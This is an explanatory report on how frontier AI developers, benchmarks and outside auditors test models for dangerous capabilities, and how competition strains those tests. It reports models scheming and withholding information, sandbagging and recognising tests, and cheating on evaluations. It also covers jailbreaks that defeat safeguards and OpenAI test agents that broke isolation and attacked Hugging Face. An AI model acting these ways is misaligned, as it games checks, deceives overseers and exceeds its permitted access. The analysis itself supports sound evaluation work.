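# Internal tests, shared benchmarks and third-party audits of AI developers, and how far they can be relied on under competition

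## What a safety evaluation is and who carries it out

A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI model, or a product built around one, could cause serious harm. The models discussed here are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, use safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. Customers, insurers and governments rely on the results, mostly without seeing how the developer got them.

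Evaluation takes place in three tiers. In the internal tier, a developer tests its own models. In the shared tier, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) compare many models, and company ratings grade developers as organisations. In the third-party tier, an organisation that the developer does not own or control tests the models or reviews the company's practices. The same test can appear in all three, so the tiers differ mainly in who writes the test, who sees the raw results and who can keep them from the public.

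### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier developers, defines safety evaluations in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* as measuring "one or more safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors" of a model or system. Capabilities, behaviours and the protections around a model each need a different kind of test.

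A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best, including on dangerous tasks. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tester who asks a chatbot about virulence factors, the features that help a microbe cause disease, and checks whether the answers are correct. An uplift study is a more expensive kind of capability test. One group works through steps of a pathogen-synthesis protocol with the model's help, while a second group has only web search. The difference between their results gives an estimate of how much the model helps. Evaluators usually run capability tests before the developer installs safeguards, since a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. They also use better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation.

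A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody tells it to do harm. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research built situations in which a model could deliberately withhold or distort information that mattered to its task, and counted how often it did. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a rate of 13% for its model o3, which fell to 0.4% after the researchers trained the model to reason about a written rule against such conduct. If the true rate is 0.4%, an evaluator who runs 100 trials has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.996 to the power of 100 is 0.67). OpenAI also warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may have distorted the results.

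A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model prevent misuse. The tester might ask a finished chatbot for help with a bomb, first openly and then in disguised form, and count how many requests it fulfills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions whenever a user asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system was released.

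The same agenda explains that evaluators need both of the first two kinds because capability determines how bad the hazard could be, while propensity affects how likely the model is to cause it. Safeguards matter even for a well-behaved model, because its users may try to misuse it. These terms are not used consistently, however. The Forum's brief has no propensity category, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) counts attempts to break through safeguards as capability testing. Interpreting a low "capability" score therefore requires knowing whether the safeguards were on. If they were, the score is evidence about refusals and provides very little information about ability.

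In nearly all of these tests, the evaluator puts the model in a situation and records its output. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) explains that evaluators rely on outputs because researchers do not yet understand the inner workings of models well enough to judge safety from them.

### The three tiers and the main actors

| | Internal | Shared | Third-party |
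|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test | The developer | The benchmark's maker or the rating organisation | The evaluator, usually within a scope agreed with the developer |
| Who runs it | The developer's staff, sometimes with hired experts | The maker, or a developer on its own model; for ratings, the rater's reviewers | The evaluator's staff, remotely or on site |
| What they can see | Potentially everything the company holds, including unfinished models and models without safeguards | Mostly the model's answers and the company's public documents | Whatever the contract allows |
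| Who decides on publication | The developer | The maker or rater; a developer that ran the test itself decides about its own score | The evaluator, the developer or both, depending on the contract |
| Who uses the result | Managers deciding on release; readers of the developer's reports | Customers, journalists, policymakers, and developers in their marketing | The developer and its board, governments, insurers, the public |

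The third-party column covers very different arrangements. One is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer for a period with some of the access that employees have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an October 2026 arrangement in which Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the evaluator's findings on risk. A month later OpenAI agreed to a six-week pilot with the research organisation Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluators may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may request redactions of other non-public information. Transluce writes that this is not comparable to employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry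 it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained similarly that none of the assessors in OpenAI's programme can read the company's internal messages.

These are the organisations that matter most across the three tiers:

- Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They build the models, run the internal tests and decide what outsiders may see.
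- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what models can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports, the documents in which a company argues how large the risk from its models is. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.
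- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour and builds tools for examining it.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work within the Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* recounts.
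- MLCommons is an industry consortium that builds shared benchmarks, including one for safety.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their safety practices.

### How internal tests came to decide releases

Internal testing is as important as it is now because developers voluntarily promised to do it. In 2023 METR proposed that developers write down in advance which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to produce one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

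A safety framework, as these policies are called, sets capability thresholds. The developer names a risk, such as help with biological weapons, defines the level of capability at which the risk becomes severe, and tests each new model against that level. In the OpenAI framework that METR reviewed, a model that reaches the "High" level cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. Test results therefore trigger business decisions, and the developer designs the tests, interprets the results and carries out the consequences.

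METR's count also shows how uneven the promises are. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the developer to full elicitation. The two companies with thresholds but no such commitment, Magic and xAI, are also the two that METR singles out for leaning heavily on benchmark scores. That is a weak combination, because a threshold catches little if the test underestimates the model. (The count took in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.)

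Companies also set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that their frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they call for tests and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" level depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent depends on the added expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI. Two honest teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company still writes its own.

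### Testing, verification and audit

Press reports often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Evaluation, of which testing is the most common form, measures or analyses some property of a model or of the company that runs it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that a company's information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. The paper calls for audits of frontier developers to be based on deep access to non-public information, and it proposes several levels of assurance. Many of its authors work at organisations that evaluate AI companies or promote auditing, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the definitions are sound whether or not one accepts it.

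Suppose a developer states that an automated monitor checks everything its model does inside the company. A tester would plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. Someone verifying the statement would search the logs for activity the monitor never covered. An auditor would do both, compare the results with the company's own framework, and ask staff what happens when an alarm goes off. If the monitor caught 95% of planted cases but covered only half of the model's activity, the verifier and the auditor would find the gap, but the tester would not.

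By this standard, much outside work to date has been testing. The team that later became METR examined an early version of GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes such early work with developers as informal pilots. It reports the team's view that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final model and the freedom to do its own further training. Such tests can still do good. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

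### From the model to the public claim

Some information about a model's real abilities is lost before the public reads about them. For example, a developer might have 100 hacking tasks and a framework that requires stronger protections for any model able to complete 50.

1. With good tools and several attempts at each task, the model can complete 60.
2. The test team is short of time, gives the model basic tools and one attempt per task, and records 45.
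3. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it without the stronger protections.
4. The developer publishes a statement that the model "did not reach" the threshold, and leaves out the score, the tools and the number of attempts.
5. An outside researcher tries the same tasks on the released model, which refuses most of them, and records 10.

The researcher's figure of 10 neither confirms nor contradicts the developer's statement. The developer would have made the same statement about a model that really could complete only 45 tasks, so a reader cannot tell the safe case from the unsafe one. A margin would have helped at the third step. If the developer had acted on any score above 40, the flawed test would still have triggered the protections.

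A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a model may also fail because the test was poor. According to the Singapore agenda, current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and so could not see dangers that arose while the company was training the model or using it internally.

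Developers usually publish a model's tests and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card, issued with the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls these cards the main means of disclosure. Yet NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that details of how a developer reached its results can be scant.

Developers have good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that certain details would help malicious actors or expose commercial secrets, and that evaluators with deep access can examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. That would repair the second and third steps, because these evaluators can see the tools, the attempts and the reasoning. The public would still have to take the evaluator's word in place of the developer's,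 which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and free to disagree.

Competition affects every step, because thorough tests take time and candid reports can reduce sales. Brundage and colleagues describe developers as pursuing capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own products are too dangerous to release, with pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. A developer that tests for longer than its rivals delays its own release while they go ahead. Outside evaluators are short of time too. NPR reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the model Astra before its 2026 release but got four. According to the reporting standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributes such terms to the companies'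 bargaining power. But Brundage and colleagues also expect credible audits to win customers for careful developers, so competition could give those developers a reason to invite scrutiny. Whether it does depends on whether buyers can tell a demanding evaluation from an easy one.

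## How a developer tests its own model

Developers test their models in roughly the same order. The test team describes a route by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, sets a threshold on that route, and chooses tasks that can stand in for the real harm. It then tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs and scores the tasks, reads the records of what the model did, and decides whether the model has reached the threshold. An error at any step carries through to the verdict, so a buyer has to know how the developer carried out each step to tell a demanding evaluation from an easy one.

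Anthropic went through these steps for chemical and biological weapons before it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones. The reasoning relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, so the tests of Mythos 5.1 matter to both verdicts. OpenAI, by contrast, declared that month in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its framework for cyberattacks.

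### Describing a route to harm

Testers begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause a catastrophe, what they would need and which part of that an AI model could supply. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make or obtain a known kind of weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new weapon and, without AI help, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

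These threat models require different tests. Under CB-1, a model could be dangerous by explaining what many graduate students already know. Under CB-2, that help would add little, because a well-funded team can hire graduate students. The model would have to supply the judgement of a top expert. In both cases, Anthropic studies whether the model can help someone through a long series of difficult steps, rather than whether it answers a single alarming question.

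A team also has to decide how many routes to cover. A narrow threat model is easy to turn into tests but leaves other routes unexamined. For Astra, OpenAI considered both a malicious user who directs the model to attack someone's systems and a model that does so without being told to. A model that acts on its own is a danger as soon as staff run it with tools and a network connection, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. A company that had considered only malicious users might have concluded that the danger begins at release.

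If a model causes harm by a route that nobody wrote down, the threat model was too narrow. Test scores can't reveal this gap in advance, because the team never built a test for that route. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) openly acknowledges this dependence on the threat model by listing "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the eight claims in its argument about misaligned models.

### Setting the threshold

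Anthropic states both of its thresholds in words. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. In practice, a model has reached CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to get all the way from design to deployment, when the same team without it would have needed one of the few specialists with that expertise.

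OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks is also defined in words, but it describes events a tester could observe. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. An expert can confirm that an exploit works by running it on a test machine, whereas confirming that a model has replaced a weapons specialist would mean carrying out the whole weapons project. People can still disagree about what counts as "many" systems, but the term is much less open to interpretation than "functionally substitute".

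For the risk that AI speeds up AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained twofold acceleration. It did not find one for Opus 5.5, and METR (2026) examined the question separately. A numerical threshold like this looks more objective, but it helps only if it measures the danger. A developer could require stronger protections for any model that answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly. That rule would be precise, but nobody knows whether a model at 80% helps a novice much more than a model at 70%.

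A threshold isn't working if the people who apply it cannot name a result that would have crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Claude Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model that Anthropic again judged not to have reached the CB-2 threshold. He agrees with the verdict but wants to know what higher score would have reversed it. He is right to ask, and the remedy would take little work. Before the first run, the test team can write down two or three sets of results that would lead it to declare the threshold reached, then publish them with the verdict.

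Thresholds also change. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report. "CB-2 not reached" may therefore mean different things for an early model and a later one, so anyone comparing the two verdicts needs the wording of the threshold used for each.

### Choosing tasks that stand in for the harm

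Anthropic cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so its testers use tasks that call for similar skills. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had panels of experts and non-experts, from inside and outside the company, probe the model across the whole process of weapons development and score its help on a standard rubric. It also ran automated tests for each threshold. The CB-2 tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package properly. In a third kind of test, five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to find new ways to develop resistance to engineered pathogens.

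That last exercise is a defensive problem, so the participants could work on it without producing anything dangerous. But Anthropic then has to assume that a model's usefulness for defence is some evidence of its usefulness for attack. This assumption is plausible for reading the literature and designing experiments, but weaker for the parts of a weapons project that have no peaceful counterpart.

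A team can easily repeat automated tests on every version of a model, but these tests only cover steps whose answers software can check. Exercises with experts can test judgement, which matters most for CB-2, but they take weeks to arrange and involve very few people. With five biologists, one unusually good or bad participant can noticeably change the average. Anthropic writes that it may skip the most laborious studies, such as uplift trials, for a model that does not push the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the assessment. This is sensible if the less laborious tests reliably show that the model does not push the frontier.

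A developer must also decide whether to test single steps, the whole chain of steps, or both. If a model gives adequate help with each step of a ten-step project 80% of the time, it would get through all ten without a failure only 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). The single-step score therefore greatly overstates how dangerous the model is in the hands of someone who must get every step right at the first try. But real teams repeat failed steps and do some steps without the model, so 11% would be too low for them. Publishing both figures gives readers a range.

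OpenAI tested Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks with ExploitBench, an existing benchmark in which a model has to develop exploits from known flaws. Astra scored 100%, so the result could not show how far its ability extended beyond the test. The flaws were also already public, so Astra's training data might have contained the solutions, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, all in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

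A large drop in the score on fresh tasks would have pointed to contamination. When every new model scores near the maximum, the team needs harder tasks, which it does not always have. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, thezvi objects that the company's autonomy tests had reached this point and that the company was deciding by general impression.

### Eliciting full ability

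Once the tasks are ready, the team has to get the model to perform as well as it can on them. The team first chooses which version to test. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and they also keep a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that refusals lowered the scores of Mythos 5.1 in expert probing, uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests, so several of the scores it reports for these tests come from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version.

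The earlier snapshot had not finished training and may have been weaker than the released model, while the final version may refuse tasks. Even the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. A reader could check that belief if the card gave the number of refusals for each test. Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, fails 35 and refuses 5. Without refusals, it would have scored between 60% and 65%. The refusals do not matter if the threshold is 70%, but if it is 62%, the team has to run those five tasks again.

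Test results also depend on the software around the model, called the harness, which supplies prompts, tools, memory for long tasks and a way to recover from errors. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept what was relevant. A tester using a simpler harness would have measured lower performance.

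The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can read and write during a test can matter just as much. The UK AI Security Institute raised this limit from 10 million to 100 million in a simulated cyberattack. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest limit. The institute had therefore measured what the model could do with 100 million tokens, and its maximum performance was higher. OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a result a lower bound.

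How much effort a tester should spend depends on the claim. To compare two models fairly, a tester should give both the same harness and the same budget, even if one of them would do better with a different setup. To decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, or whether its safeguards hold, the tester needs the strongest setup that a capable attacker might plausibly use. When the UK institute tested the protections on GPT-5.5, its experts built their own harness and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Testers who had only typed in requests by hand might have reported that the safeguards were sound.

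Poor elicitation nearly always lowers a capability score. It can therefore cast serious doubt on a verdict like "CB-2 not reached" but hardly any on OpenAI's verdict on Astra, since better elicitation could only have made Astra look more capable. A team should suspect poor elicitation if scores are still climbing when the budget runs out, if a day of work on the prompts produces a large gain, or if a new model does worse than its predecessor for no clear reason. Sometimes the developer already knows its elicitation was poor. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic judged one test of that model's covert abilities so under-elicited that this undermined confidence in the result, and had no other test to replace it.

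### Running the test and counting successes

Few tasks give the same result every time, so a team has to decide how many times to repeat each one. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 attempts. If its true chance of success on one attempt is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. So with the usual 95% confidence, the team can rule out only success rates above 9.5%. To rule out rates above 1%, it would need 299 failures in a row.

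An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even if the model's success rate is low. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%, so an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. The model that failed 30 times could still have a true success rate of 9.5%, in which case the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be above 99%.

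The second calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they are not. A model that fails because it lacks a crucial fact will probably fail on the fiftieth attempt for the same reason. The attacker also has to recognise a success. That is easy for many cyberattacks, since the exploit either works or does not. In biology each check may take weeks of laboratory work and scarce materials, so 50 attempts are far more expensive. For this reason OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of a success. At a 5% success rate, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. If one attempt costs $10, a success costs about $200, which almost anyone could pay. If one attempt costs $50,000, a success costs about $1 million.

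Scoring is simple when software can check the answer, but much harder when people have to judge the quality of a plan. After an exercise like the one Anthropic ran with biologists, graders estimate how long the same work would have taken without the model. Mowshowitz quotes estimates from the Mythos 5.2 card of 15 working days for work done with that model and 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If the participants had 16 hours, or two working days, Opus 5.5 made them roughly four times faster and Mythos 5.2 roughly seven and a half times faster.

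Those figures are large, but they are estimates, because no second group did the same work without a model, as one would in an uplift trial. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another), but people can misjudge how they would have managed without a tool they have just used. The graders also rated how feasible each proposal was, and thezvi quotes the finding that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10. These scores suggest that the model was helping people produce weak plans quickly, although a team that looked only at the time saved could conclude that it was close to replacing an expert.

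A result is fragile if it depends on one debatable scoring rule. The simplest check is to score the same records under two reasonable rules. If the verdict changes, it reflects the choice of rule more than the model.

### Reading the transcripts

Testers learn how a model got its score by reading the transcripts, which record its answers, its actions and often its written reasoning. They look for refusals, for tasks that were impossible because a file was missing or the answer key was wrong, and for answers that the model found without doing the work. OpenAI recommends reviewing a sample of transcripts every time a team runs an assessment.

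There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so developers have another AI model do much of the reading. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance. If such a check finds no cases, the rate of these behaviors in the full set is very probably below 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as before. This bound assumes that the checking model catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 0.6%, and if it shares the blind spots of the model it is checking, there may be no useful bound.

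#### Cheating

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The result depended almost entirely on what it did with the cheating attempts:

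| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a very capable model, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

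Counting every cheat as a success overstates what a model can do honestly, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might also have managed the task without the shortcut. How to score cheating depends on what the team wants to know. A stolen answer doesn't show that a model can do a month of software work, though it does show how the model behaves when a task is hard and a shortcut is available.

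The size of the effect depends on which tasks the model cheats on. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified some successes. When Anthropic rechecked a web-search benchmark for Claude Opus 4.6, it found 11 unintended solutions. After it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8 of them, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A few cheats hardly change the score on a large set of similar questions, but they can decide the result when only a few long tasks separate a strong model from a very strong one.

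#### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness distorts capability and propensity tests differently. In a propensity test, a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the developer underestimates how often it misbehaves. In a capability test, a model may sandbag, or deliberately do badly, to avoid the expected consequences of a high score.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If that share rises to 90%, the developer will measure 1%, and the model will appear to have improved fivefold even though its behaviour with real users hasn't changed.

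A model's awareness of being tested can grow during training. In an experimental training run that OpenAI and Apollo Research described in September 2025, the rate at which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. More recent results are higher, though the tests differ. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. In 52% of these cases, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it took the situation for an alignment test, compared with none of the cases without that setting. OpenAI reports that the model still answered nearly everything correctly. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model does not sandbag or whether it recognised a test for sandbagging and gave the answers that would pass.

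These rates are based on what a model writes in its reasoning, so they can miss awareness that it doesn't write down. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, was not much reassured, because other analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish a test from real use without mentioning it. A falling rate may therefore mean that models have become less suspicious, or only that they have stopped writing their suspicions down. METR makes a similar point about misconduct. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice, and would worry more about a future model that showed far less misconduct, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

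Developers try to make their tests harder for the model to recognise. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) explains that Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests for Opus 5.5. This should help, but a more realistic test also gives the model more realistic things to do, so developers need to be more careful about where they run it.

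### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (copies of a model working on their own with tools) were taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, though OpenAI had believed they were isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, so the attack was cheating in METR's sense.

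The incident shows that measuring a model's full ability conflicts with preventing accidents. To measure it, testers remove safeguards, supply powerful tools, allow a large budget and tell the model to attack something, and each of these choices makes an accident more likely and more serious. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That may well be true, but it also means that the company ran its models with weaker safeguards in the test than in public use.

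Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Astra had not been involved, but OpenAI built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of working on the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Both ran without the production safeguards that would normally stop them.

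That is a large improvement, and it probably reflects a real change in training. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and on whether Astra recognised the situation. Thirty clean runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 9.5%, far too high for a model that OpenAI runs in thousands of copies. Anyone who designs such a test should secure the test environment for the most capable and least cooperative model it might have to hold, and stop the run at the first sign of activity outside the environment.

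### Deciding whether the model has reached the threshold

By this point the team has scores, expert ratings, transcripts and a list of doubts about each. Someone has to use these to make a yes-or-no decision, often close to a release date. Anthropic looks at the version it intends to release and at the trend across earlier snapshots.

Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it treats recent models as having passed. It applies the matching protections, which include software that screens conversations as they happen, controlled access for exempted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. The company considers the remaining risk low but not negligible. This approach is sound, because an error in the tests can no longer leave a dangerous model unprotected. However, the screening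 blocks some requests from legitimate biologists. The approach also produces less evidence, since Anthropic may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold once the protections are in place.

For CB-2, Anthropic did make the judgement, and based it on the model's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 struggled to come up with new ideas, chose poor strategies, was badly calibrated on technical questions and made mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of these weaknesses. This argument fits the threshold well, because a model has not replaced an expert if a team still needs one to catch its mistakes.

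That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, some of the weaknesses may come from the setup. In the later exercise with Mythos 5.2, participants reported serious problems with the product and its tools that the model did not necessarily cause. A determined team with months to spare could fix them. Second, comparing a model only with its predecessor can hide a large change that comes in small steps. Mythos 5.1 was modestly better than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 differed modestly from Mythos 5.1. Four gains of 15% in a row add up to 75%. Mowshowitz accepts the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that this method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. A team can guard against this by comparing each new model with both the previous model and a fixed reference, such as the first model it tested against the threshold.

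Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Those safeguards will limit the damage if the CB-2 verdict is wrong. They matter more than any single score because every test behind the verdict could have missed something.

OpenAI based its decision about Astra on what the model did in tests. On 7 August, after a few days of new results, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It then ran further tests, including expert-led assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a complete attack on the computer running it. Astra did something similar with an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the threshold.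 One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI was extrapolating too, though towards the more cautious conclusion.

OpenAI can still sell a model that reaches "Critical" if it judges the safeguards sufficient, and Astra went on sale two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting past the refusals would be 59%, so OpenAI has to depend on its other safeguards, which include automated screening and closer monitoring of risky accounts. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access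 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A developer may keep revising its tests after a model goes on sale. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card saying it had updated some of the alignment tests, and it put the results from the new versions in an appendix. Corrections like this are a good sign because they mean somebody is still checking. But two people can now quote different results for the same model from the same card, so anyone who relies on a figure should record the date of the card version it came from.

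## How competition affects testing time, reporting and release

A developer that tests for longer before release gives its rivals time to sell, while it loses little by correcting a test after release. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why a developer might cut testing short even if it would prefer that everyone tested fully.

### The release race as a game

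Two developers, A and B, are about to release similar models. Each can test fully or cut testing short. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, and higher is better.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing short |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts testing short** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose developers A and B each choose between testing fully and cutting testing short. If B tests fully, A gets 3 points by testing fully and 4 by cutting testing short, because it then reaches customers first. If B cuts testing short, A gets 1 point by testing fully and 2 by cutting testing short. A therefore gains a point by cutting testing short whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut testing short and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both tested fully. Game theorists call this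 a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to AI companies in 2026.

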